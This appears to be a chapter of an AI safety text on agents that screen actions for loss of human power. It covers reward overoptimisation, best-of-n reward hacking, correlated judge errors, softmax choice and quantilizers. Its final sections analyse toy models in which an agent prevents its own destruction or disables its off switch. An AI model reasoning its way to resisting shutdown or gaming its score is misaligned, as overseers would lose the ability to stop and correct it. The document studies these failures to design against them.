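A score that counts task value and ignores human power is an incomplete objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves results about agents that optimise such objectives. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, each with a floor below which it cannot fall. Their utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute. Resources are limited by the constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increases with each attribute. The agent's objective increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and the agent keeps improving it towards the highest achievable value.

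Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an ignored attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

This may do little harm if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem covers the case where it isn't. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising the incomplete objective eventually lowers people's utility to any given level, however low, if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without the condition, this result fails for at least one incomplete objective.

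Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 5, 5 and 7 and cannot fall below zero, and the system's objective counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

| What the system may change | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
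|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting state) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| All four | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue and engagement | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5 | 7 | 19.2 |
| All except well-being | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 7 | 17.1 |

The third row illustrates another of their results. If the agent keeps every ignored attribute at its starting level, and its objective correctly values the remaining attributes, then any gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility. A perfect screen for everything people care about would work like this. A screen for human power is more like the last row, because it protects one ignored attribute and leaves the agent free to use up the others. In that row, people end up worse off than they started.

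The first theorem also suggests that if reducing human power increases task value, an agent will tend to use its whole allowance, so a pass mark of 0.5 bits would tend to produce a loss of about 0.5 bits with every action. But the theorems describe an agent that can make small trades between attributes indefinitely, and a purchasing agent with four options may have no such trade available. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person's power also can't fall below zero bits, so the second theorem predicts severe harm only if having no power is bad enough. Neither theorem involves mistaken predictions, so false passes are an additional problem.

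Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can reach the best outcome by repeatedly updating the objective, if utility is concave and the resource limit convex. At each step, people let the agent trade off only two attributes, the one that adds the most utility per unit of resource and the one that adds the least. In the example, these are revenue and well-being. With the other two attributes held fixed, both move to 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. This works only if the agent leaves people able to change its objective, which is one of the abilities a power screen protects.

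### Learned scores under strong optimisation

In practice the score often comes from a trained model, whose scores can also be wrong. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as an agent optimises a learned score more strongly, the score keeps rising while true performance peaks and then falls. *The Veto Variable* points out that their measure of true performance was itself the output of a fixed model standing in for human judgements.

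Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern when they trained a language model to answer medical questions. During training, a cheap judge model graded its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Grading each step on a random half of the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

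*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a sharper decline in a legal-reasoning model. Training on a stand-in reward cut the model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

These experiments are most relevant if designers train the agent with the screen in place, because training can then reward whatever gets past the screen. If the screen operates only when the agent acts, a closer comparison is *best-of-n* selection, in which a system generates $n$ candidates and takes the one with the highest score. The winner's score tends to be too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overvalued the prize. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as $n$ grows, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction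 exactly once.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain which of these happens. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of candidates whose score is at percentile $u$, written as a number from 0 to 1. The average quality of the winner is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1%, so a model's average accuracy may matter little to the result. If quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the winner's quality keeps improving with $n$ when the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough, the winner's quality eventually falls back to that of a random pick, because an extreme score then more likely comes from a large error than from a good answer.

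Gui and colleagues also examined 13 learned scoring models on five tasks. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. The failure therefore seems real but uncommon, at least with up to 32 candidates.

The same reasoning applies to a screen if $Q(u)$ is instead the chance that a passing action at percentile $u$ is disempowering. In the example with 1,000 candidates, false passes make up about 0.1% of passing actions, but they have the highest scores. If designers tested the agent with 20 candidates at a time, two of them disempowering, it would take a disempowering action in 2% of decisions, compared with 63% with 1,000 candidates.

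*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. But if a screen underestimates every loss of human power by 0.6 bits, an action that causes a 1-bit loss appears to cause a 0.4-bit loss and passes. Unlike a learned score, a screen doesn't reward an action for appearing safer than the pass mark requires, so once the action passes, optimisation doesn't push the power estimate further into error.

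### A second opinion on the winner

Designers could use separate models for screening and scoring, which helps when a single mistake would both hide a loss of human power and inflate a score. If a supplier's brochure falsely promises easy cancellation and huge savings, a model that relies on it will miss the loss and score the action too highly, while a separate scoring model might discount the savings. Separate models make no difference in the example with 1,000 candidates, because the scores there are correct and the disempowering actions really are the best ones for the task.

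The agent can catch a false pass by checking the winning action again with a more detailed model before taking it. If the action fails, the agent moves on to the next best and checks that. The detailed model takes more computation, but the agent usually needs to run it on only a few actions. The second check helps less when the two models often make the same mistakes.

| Share of the first model's false passes that the second repeats | Chance of taking a disempowering action |
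|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 86.5% | 58% |
| 96% | 62% |

The last two shares come from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared two cheap models that grade texts by returning only probabilities with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The more expensive models gave the same wrong answer on 96.0% of one cheap model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, the share would have been about half. Sending only the doubtful cases to a more expensive model improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers set the thresholds with hindsight. Grading essays and chatbot replies is different from predicting losses of power, and some of the apparent errors may be faults in the human labels, so the table's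 last two rows illustrate a risk to a power screen but don't measure it.

Adding more models may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, $k$ models are worth about

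$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 may be debatable.

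A power screen relies on numerical estimates, and models share errors in these too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small language models made rough estimates of quantities and tended to err on the same items in the same direction. Averaging across models in the main test did not reduce this shared bias. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced them nearly fourfold.

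Two models that share training data can make the same mistake even when they have no code in common. Suppose the company's contract files record prices and deliveries but not what happened when customers tried to leave. A coarse model and a detailed one trained on those files could both predict that exclusive contracts cause no trouble. The detailed model might predict deliveries to the hour, but it would be no better at predicting what happens when a customer tries to leave.

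Choosing a more accurate model or one from another developer may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make judges' errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or base architecture. But the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. It also lists features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of shared errors, though removing the suspect answers changed little.

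A second check is probably most useful when it uses different evidence from the first. For example, the agent could have a lawyer look for the cancellation clause before it signs the exclusive contract, or ask the manager to log in without its help before it changes the company's password.

### Stricter pass marks and shorter lists

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a learned score most needs to be accurate among the best answers. By the same logic, a screen should be most careful with the actions most likely to score highest. Suppose a screen passes actions whose predicted loss of human power is below 0.5 bits, and its prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. An action that actually reduces human power by 2 bits then has a 0.13% chance of passing. With 100 such actions and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 13%. Lowering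 the pass mark to zero for high-scoring actions reduces that chance to 0.3%, but the screen then blocks half of the high-scoring actions that don't reduce human power, up from 16%.

This is the reverse of a penalty, which lets an action reduce people's power more if it is valuable enough. It works against random errors but not against details the model leaves out, such as who holds the company's password.

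Considering fewer candidates leaves fewer chances for a false pass, whatever causes the errors. The table is based on the earlier assumptions that a tenth of candidates are disempowering and that each of those has an independent 1% chance of passing, and on the further assumption that all harmless candidates pass. The last column shows where the best harmless candidate ranks, on average, among all the harmless actions the agent might have considered.

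| Candidates | Chance of taking a disempowering action | Best harmless candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | Top 10% |
| 50 | 5% | Top 2.2% |
| 100 | 10% | Top 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Top 0.1% |

When the agent is buying components, a deal in the top 2% is probably good enough, so it has little reason to consider 1,000 deals. A search for a new drug might need a list that long.

Gui and colleagues tested a way to set such a limit from data. They used half the data to decide whether and where to cap the number of candidates, and the other half to measure the effect. The caps raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points in the six failing combinations, and by less than 1 point on average across all 65, compared with always taking the best of 32. The method needs examples with known true outcomes. For a power screen, these would include actions that passed and then reduced people's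 power, so designers would have to gather them mainly from simulations.

The risk still adds up over repeated decisions. Over twenty decisions with 50 candidates each, the chance of at least one disempowering action is 63%, the same as for one decision with 1,000 candidates.

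## Drawing one action at random

The choice rule receives a list of actions and their scores. The highest-scoring action is more likely than most to be a mistake, because false passes and inflated scores both tend to be near the top of the list. Always taking the highest score also lets tiny differences decide which action is chosen. If two suppliers' contracts both deserve a score of 6, and one supplier exaggerates enough to score 6.1, that supplier wins every time. Under a softmax rule of strength 1, the exaggeration raises its chance only from 50% to 52.5%.

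### Softmax and its strength

Under the softmax rule, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=e^{\beta\,(S(a)-S(b))}$$

When the strength $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent becomes a maximiser. For values in between, the rule has the highest entropy of any rule with the same average score.

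The table applies this to the purchasing agent. It shows the average value of the agent's choice when the screen correctly blocks the exclusive contract, and the chance that the agent signs that contract when the screen lets it through.

| Strength $\beta$ | Average value if the screen works | Chance of signing after a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 82% |
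| 1 | 5.7 | 97.6% |
| No limit | 6 | 100% |

With only four actions, no strength brings the risk below 25%, and reducing it to 25% loses more than a third of the value. Randomness helps far more when there are hundreds of candidates and few are false passes.

The effect of the strength $\beta$ also depends on the units of the score. If designers switch from counting thousands of pounds to counting pounds, the same $\beta$ turns a cautious agent into a near-maximiser. They can avoid this by deciding how many times as likely the best action should be as the worst, then calculating $\beta$ from that ratio. For example, if scores run from 0 to 6 and the best action should be 100 times as likely as the worst, $\beta$ is $\ln(100)/6$, or about 0.77.

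Heitzig and Potham, whose score $Q$ is long-term human power in bits, use powers of two:

$$\pi(a)\propto 2^{\beta Q(a)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action that leaves people one more bit of power is twice as likely to be drawn, and with $\beta = 5$ it is 32 times as likely. Because $Q$ is a logarithm, delaying all of people's goals equally subtracts the same number of bits from every action's $Q$, so the odds don't change. If the agent used raw chances of success, the differences would shrink as the goals became more distant, and it would be almost as likely to destroy them as to preserve them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* writes its rule as a power law, which is the same kind of rule before taking logarithms.

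Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta$ finite because their model may be wrong or their measure incomplete, but if $\beta$ is too small, the agent often takes actions that reduce human power by its own measure. A screen removes many of the openly disempowering actions beforehand, so an agent with a screen can probably use a smaller $\beta$ than one without.

### Listing the same action ten times

Softmax gives weight to every entry on the list, so an option's chance of being chosen depends on how many entries describe it. Suppose we replace "ask the manager first" on the purchasing agent's list with ten near-identical variants, such as asking by email, by phone or in slightly different words. Each variant still scores 5 and has a weight of 148. The total chance of asking rises from 27% to 79%, and the chance of signing the flexible contract falls from 73% to 21%, although neither option's score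 has changed. In general, $n$ copies of an action have the same effect as adding $\ln(n)/\beta$ to its score, which is 2.3 points for ten copies at strength 1.

Here the duplicates happen to make a cautious choice more likely. But if the component that proposes actions offers 50 wordings of one mediocre contract that scores 4, the agent signs one of them 83% of the time.

One remedy is to group actions with the same predicted outcome, draw a group, and then draw an action from within it. The coarse world model already merges similar actions, so it could supply the groups, although it might also put the flexible and exclusive contracts together. Another remedy is to give each action a starting weight $p_0(a)$ and multiply:

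$$\pi(a)\propto p_0(a)\,e^{\beta S(a)}$$

If asking first has a starting weight of 1/4, its ten variants get 1/40 each and the total chance of asking returns to 27%, but someone then has to choose the starting weights.

Counting outcomes also explains why choosing at random doesn't prevent power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the earlier theorems about optimal agents to many other kinds of agent. In their version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. A player who picks one of these three outcomes at random survives two times in three. Their general result covers any decision procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that whenever it favours dying, some swap of its inputs makes it favour surviving.

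Softmax has this property, because swapping two scores swaps the probabilities. Suppose the three outcomes have scores of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. As in the earlier shutdown example, a maximiser survives in four of the six orders. A softmax agent of strength 0.05 is more likely to survive than die in all six, because death has a probability of only 42% even when it scores 10. Softer choice can therefore make the tendency to survive stronger. The theorem is about the agent keeping its own options, so it doesn't show that people lose theirs, but it does suggest that a random draw can't replace the screen.

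### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that starts from behaviour people already trust. Her *quantilizer*, presented at a workshop in 2016, needs a trusted distribution $D$, which gives each action a probability. It might reflect how often a person would take each action. The agent then follows four steps:

1. Sort the actions by score.
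2. Choose a fraction $q$, such as 0.1.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability in $D$.
4. Draw one of them, in proportion to its probability in $D$.

When $q = 1$, the agent imitates $D$, and as $q$ approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action in $D$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

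The guarantee takes one line to prove. The agent divides the probability of each kept action by $q$ and sets the others to zero, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, therefore,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{D}[c]$$

At $q = 0.1$, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trusted actions occurs at most once in 1,000 actions drawn by the rule. The risk gets that high only if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, which makes the rule attractive when a measure of human power may have left something out.

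Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher score with the same protection. Designers who know only the average harm from trusted behaviour can't rule out that all of it comes from the action the agent favours most. A maximiser might choose an action that a person takes once in a million times, and the expected harm could then be a million times the trusted average.

The multiplier is much less reassuring for harms that people commit fairly often. Suppose the company's buyers, offered the four options in the purchasing example, would wait 20% of the time, ask first 40%, sign the flexible contract 35% and sign the exclusive one 5%. Without a screen, the top tenth is made up of the exclusive contract's 5% and 5 percentage points of the flexible contract's 35%. The agent therefore signs the exclusive contract half the time, ten times as often as the buyers do. If the supplier inflates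 the contract's value from 10 to 20, the agent still signs it half the time, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking. A softmax rule of strength 1 with the same starting weights would go from signing it 85% of the time to signing it almost every time.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A trusted distribution can come from records of what people did, and a language model trained only to predict human writing could be another source. The agent can draw ten actions from such a model and take the one with the highest score, without listing every possible action. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, and the probability of that is at most ten times its probability in a single draw from $D$, so the tenfold bound holds here too.

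But records of human behaviour include misconduct, and behaviour that is harmless for one buyer may be harmful for an agent that makes a thousand purchases an hour. The distribution can also be the wrong kind. If it gave equal probability to every ten-digit binary command, each would have a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ would almost always choose the most damaging command if that command scored highest. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and an author writing for Forethought calls the question of how to train one an open problem. Choosing $q$ is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

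Screening changes the trusted distribution. If the screen passes actions that make up 90% of $D$, rescaling their probabilities to total 100% and keeping the top tenth makes an action up to 11 times as likely as before. If the screen passes only 5%, the factor is up to 200, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm could become 1 in 50. The actions that pass a strict screen may also be unrepresentative of human behaviour.

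Designers can keep the original bound by measuring the top tenth against the original distribution, $D$. The agent would go down the ranking of passing actions until those it had included held 10% of the probability in $D$, and use its default if all the passing actions together held less than that. A screen that removes 99% of the probability of harmful actions would then lower the bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

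In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, where a maximiser took a disempowering action 63% of the time, drawing evenly from the top tenth of those that passed would reduce this to about 1.1%. A designer who was sure that false passes had the very highest scores could also discard the top nine or so candidates before drawing, which would remove nearly all the remaining risk. Taylor's theorem does not support this extra cut, because it assumes nothing about where the harm lies. The cut relies on an assumption about the screen's errors, and it would sometimes discard the best honest deals.

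### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what the bound requires. The score leaves out some effects of each action, and the bound is useful only if there is a limit to how *good* these hidden effects can be. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. Trusted behaviour does no harm on average, yet the top tenth by score might consist entirely of costly actions. If $k$ is the average hidden loss under $D$ and no hidden benefit exceeds $c$, the guarantee is

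$$\mathbb E[\text{true value}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[\text{score}]-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $q = 0.1$, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guaranteed value by 9. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating $D$ has any guarantee. A power screen can avoid this by defining the harm as an event, such as "the manager loses more than 0.5 bits". An event's probability can't be negative, so unusually empowering actions can't offset the harmful ones in the average.

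Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading rewards. A car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but its reward measured how far right it was. A one-legged robot had to hop, but its reward measured how far it leaned forward. A pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward was only the score. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the fraction of human-played games that earned the most reward, so these quantilizers selected among whole games rather than single moves.

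In all three games, agents trained to maximise the reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. In the hopping game, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a larger $q$ hardly improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In theory, pinball should have suited them best, because it was the only game in which every hidden effect was harmful. Carey points out that the networks only approximated the intended distribution. The pinball data also contained just 380 games, so its top 1% was about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

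### Aiming for a target

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. Heitzig and several collaborators have designed agents that are instead given a target score, called an *aspiration*, and that miss it by overshooting as much as by undershooting. This is stricter than ordinary *satisficing*, which requires a score of at least 60, for example, and so leaves an agent free to maximise.

Suppose the manager wants 60 components on average. For each action, the agent works backwards through its world model to find the lowest and highest averages it could achieve after taking it. It then picks the value in that range closest to the target.

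| Action | Lowest average | Highest average | Target if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the regular supplier | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Enter an auction | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Import | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Next, the agent picks one action with a value of 60 or less and one with a value of 60 or more, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average value exactly 60. It could toss a fair coin between the regular supplier and importing, or simply enter the auction.

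After each action, the agent adjusts its target to the new situation. Suppose the auction gives it an even chance of a large slot, with room for 40 to 120 components, or a small slot, with room for 20 to 40. The target of 60 was 60% of the way from 30 to 80, so the agent aims 60% of the way through whichever range it gets. Its new target is 88 components in the large slot or 32 in the small one, which still average 60.

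Because every step preserves the average, the agent provably meets its target in expectation, provided that the target was achievable at the start and the world model's probabilities are correct. The same method works for a target range, such as 55 to 65. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once, such as the number of components and their cost. The achievable averages then form a region instead of an interval. The region's shape can be complicated, so the algorithm approximates it with *simplices*, which are triangles for two quantities and tetrahedra for three, and keeps the target achievable as it passes the target forward.

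Many different policies can meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them for safety. Heitzig and his collaborators suggest filtering the candidates by one safety criterion after another, then drawing from those that remain at random, with softmax probabilities based on the last criterion. One of those filters could screen out actions that reduce human power. The agent would then have to calculate its ranges using only actions that pass the screen, because otherwise its target might depend on an action it later has to discard.

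But hitting an average is a weak requirement. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature on average could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Heitzig and his collaborators raised this example themselves and looked for criteria that would keep an agent away from extremes. In one test case, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. Picking two a day would be enough. A criterion that kept the remaining target near the middle of the achievable range made the agent pick six apples on each of the first two days. A criterion that favoured moderate daily amounts made it do nothing for four days, pick two on the fifth and six on each of the last two. Both criteria took only the next step into account, and the group turned to measures that include later steps.

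### A small risk, many times over

Drawing an action at random doesn't stop small risks from adding up. If a random draw and a good screen together reduce the chance of a disempowering action to 1 in 1,000 per decision, the chance of taking at least one such action over 1,000 independent decisions is still about 63%.

If the screen makes the same mistake every day, choosing at random mostly delays the harm. A maximiser takes a false pass with the highest score the first time it appears. An agent that gives it a 1% chance each day has a 50% chance of having taken it by the 69th day. The delay is useful mainly if people are reviewing the agent's decisions and can find the fault in the meantime.

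Repetition is a worse problem for quantilizers, which MIRI reports behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a way of taking control of a company has ten steps, and an ordinary buyer has a 10% chance of taking each one. A buyer would complete all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If each step has the highest score when the agent chooses it, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes every step with certainty. Each draw stays within the tenfold bound, but over ten draws the bound grows to $10^{10}$.

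One reply is to draw whole plans instead of single actions. The trusted distribution then gives the ten-step plan a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and a single draw raises that to at most 1 in a billion. With four actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences, but the agent doesn't have to list them. It can use a model of human buyers to generate ten complete plans, then choose the best.

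Drawing whole plans is safer partly because it optimises much less. Suppose the agent makes 100 independent decisions, and the values of ordinary actions at each one are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Drawing from the top tenth at every decision gains about 175 over ordinary behaviour. Drawing once from the top tenth of whole plans gains only about 17.5, because good and bad choices mostly cancel out within a plan. Drawing plans of ten decisions each would gain about 55, but the ten draws would again allow a factor of $10^{10}$ in the worst case.

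Drawing whole plans also avoids the interruptions that can occur when an agent draws each step separately. Suppose that moving to a new supplier takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent has a 5% chance of drawing something else. It would complete the move without interruption only 36% of the time, and might stop after cancelling the old contract but before signing the new one. A good score would favour continuing more strongly at that point, but softmax would always leave some chance of stopping. An agent that draws a plan once can follow it, screening each step before taking it and drawing again only if the screen blocks a step or something unexpected happens.

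Choosing at random is sometimes a mistake. If braking scores 10 and swerving scores 8, a car using a softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ swerves 12% of the time. When there are few options, the scores are reliable and one action is clearly best, random choice loses value and adds almost no safety. Designers could use a larger $\beta$ for such decisions, but the agent would need a way to recognise them, and an overconfident model would put too many decisions in this category.

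### Handing the choice to a maximiser

An agent that avoids maximising might still build or hire a maximiser, because a maximiser is a very effective way to get a result that is good enough. The purchasing agent's softmax draw could likewise select "let this negotiation program get the best deal it can". The program would then make every later decision without screening actions or choosing among them at random.

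MIRI answers that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under $D$, the quantilizer will rarely do it. For example, if its probability under $D$ is one in a million and $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's chance of choosing it is at most 1 in 100,000 per draw.

This answer gets weaker as delegation becomes normal. If the company's buyers already hand one negotiation in five to an automated agent, launching one is an ordinary act in their records, and the bound no longer restricts it. Heitzig and his collaborators have considered a further rule against causing other agents to maximise, but left it outside their project. A screen offers some protection, because launching a program is an action with predicted effects on people's power. But the agent then has to predict what a maximiser would do, which is harder than predicting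 its own next purchase. A designer might reasonably discard any action that starts another agent unless that agent runs the same screen.

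## Commands, irreversible acts and shutdown

An agent that protects human power still has to follow orders, including orders to stop. Heitzig and Potham worked out how an agent that softly maximises human power would respond to orders in several toy models, each with one person and a handful of actions. An agent that uses human power only to screen out actions behaves differently in most of these cases, and the screen can make it refuse to shut down unless its designers prevent this.

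### Choices, confirmations and commitments

The maximising agent limits how many options it offers, because people choose less reliably from long menus. Someone who chooses with strength 3 gets about 19 options, as calculated earlier, and someone who chooses with strength 1 gets two. Below a strength of about 0.88 she gets only one, so she has no choice. With $\zeta = 2$, two options that she picks correctly with probability $p$ add up to $2p^2$, while a single certain outcome counts as 1. The agent therefore lets her choose only if it expects her to choose correctly more than 71% of the time, and it decides for her if it wrongly expects less than that.

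It also asks for confirmation before it acts. In the earlier example, with a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the best number of matching orders was two, the original and one confirmation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gave three for the same values, because its formula did not discount the time the first round of questions takes.

The best number of matching orders to require first rises with the human's error rate, then falls. By the newer formula, it is one at an error rate of 1%, two at 10% and three at 30%, but one again at 49%. Someone who is wrong about half the time keeps contradicting herself, so each extra question mostly restarts the exchange. Greater patience raises the number, to four at a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.9999. These figures assume that the agent cares only about her power at the moment it sets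 the rule. An agent that also cares about her later power asks more often, since carrying out an irreversible order ends her chance to change her mind. It still obeys eventually, because otherwise she could never attain what she asked for.

The third result is that a robot can increase a person's power by making a binding promise. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them but can communicate only by pressing one of two buttons. If the robot simply does A, she can attain only one goal, so her power is 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, in the model she presses one at random, so she has a 50% chance of getting the task she wants and her power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, her power is 1 bit when she never presses the wrong one, and 0.7 bits when she presses the right one 90% of the time.

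Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for a perfectly rational person and an agent that strictly maximises. If the agent can commit to any plan, it does best to commit to the one it would have followed anyway. This doesn't change its behaviour, but it lets the person plan around it. A real plan would be too complicated to announce in full, so they also consider an agent with a few buttons to label. It would sort the person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, and assign each button the plan that best serves its group.

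### The pause button and the destroy button

In the fourth model the agent can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The proof treats power as a number of attainable goals. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the agent's help and 90 without it, and that the ability to pause the agent counts as one more. Let $p$ be the share of the time she would keep it paused. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the agent enables the pause button if

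$$\frac{1-\gamma p}{101}+\frac{\gamma p}{91}<\frac{1}{100}$$

The left side is the average shortfall of power with the button working, and the right side is the shortfall with it disabled. The condition holds if she would keep the agent paused less than about 9% of the time, which matches the one-in-eleven boundary Heitzig and Potham found numerically.

The destroy button also adds one goal, but pressing it removes the agent's help forever. If the human never pauses the agent, it leaves the destroy button enabled only if her chance of pressing it is below about 1 in 1,200 per step. For most probabilities, the agent therefore allows a pause but prevents its own destruction.

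The more the agent helps, the less it tolerates interruption. If the human could attain only 50 goals without it, the agent would disable the pause button once it expected to spend more than about 1% of the time paused. The calculation also assumes that the agent is useful. In it, she presses the buttons with a fixed probability whatever the agent is doing, whereas real people mostly use an off switch when something has gone wrong. An agent that wrongly believes it is helping would use this reasoning to keep itself running when it should be stopped.

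None of these results has experimental support. The one simulation in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* is the small grid described earlier, in which a robot fetches a key and opens a door for a person. It contains no orders or buttons, so it does not test whether such a robot would let the person switch it off. The simulated person learned first, with small extra rewards for moving closer to her target. The robot then learned a table of values, one for each state and action, with a reward that depended only on her power. Its softmax strength rose to 5 during training.

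### Why a screen can refuse a shutdown order

A screen doesn't produce any of the helpful habits, such as asking for confirmation or making promises. Omitting them doesn't reduce human power compared with doing nothing, so designers have to reward these habits in the evaluation stage or write them in as rules.

A screen works better for acts that nobody can undo. In another of the 2025 examples, a robot opens boxes of switches, some of which might destroy the world. Because a softmax rule gives every action some probability, the robot would occasionally flip a destructive switch. The suggested remedy is for the robot to plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but then act with a higher softmax strength so that it makes fewer. A screen that recognises the destructive switches would remove flipping them from the robot's options.

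Shutdown is harder. Suppose the manager can attain eight goals with the purchasing agent's help and four without it, and both sets include having the agent switched off. If she orders it to shut down, obeying reduces her power from 3 bits to 2, a larger loss than a pass mark of 0.5 bits allows. Disabling the off switch removes only one of the eight goals, a loss of 0.19 bits, so it passes. A switched-off agent signs no contracts, which also counts in favour of disabling the switch at the evaluation stage.

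A physical switch that cuts the power avoids the first problem because the agent doesn't have to do anything, but it doesn't address the second. Designers could try three repairs.

One option is to exempt shutdown orders from the screen. They would have to skip the later stages too. If obeying only passed the screen, and then scored 0 against 6 for a flexible contract, a softmax agent of strength 1 would almost never obey. The program also has to check who gave the order, and some agents need a safe way to stop. For example, the heating agent could set the thermostat to 15 degrees first. But the exemption applies only once an order is given, so the agent may still disable the switch beforehand.

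Another option is to give the goal "the agent is off" a very large weight when measuring the manager's power. With a weight of 7, obeying a shutdown command reduces her power by 0.49 bits and passes, while disabling the switch reduces it by a full bit and fails. But the weight also makes other losses look smaller. Suppose a contract would leave the agent running but take away four of the manager's seven other goals. Afterwards she could attain the same three goals as after a shutdown, and could still switch the agent off. The contract and the shutdown therefore have the same measured loss whatever the weight, so any weight that lets the agent obey the command also lets it sign the contract.

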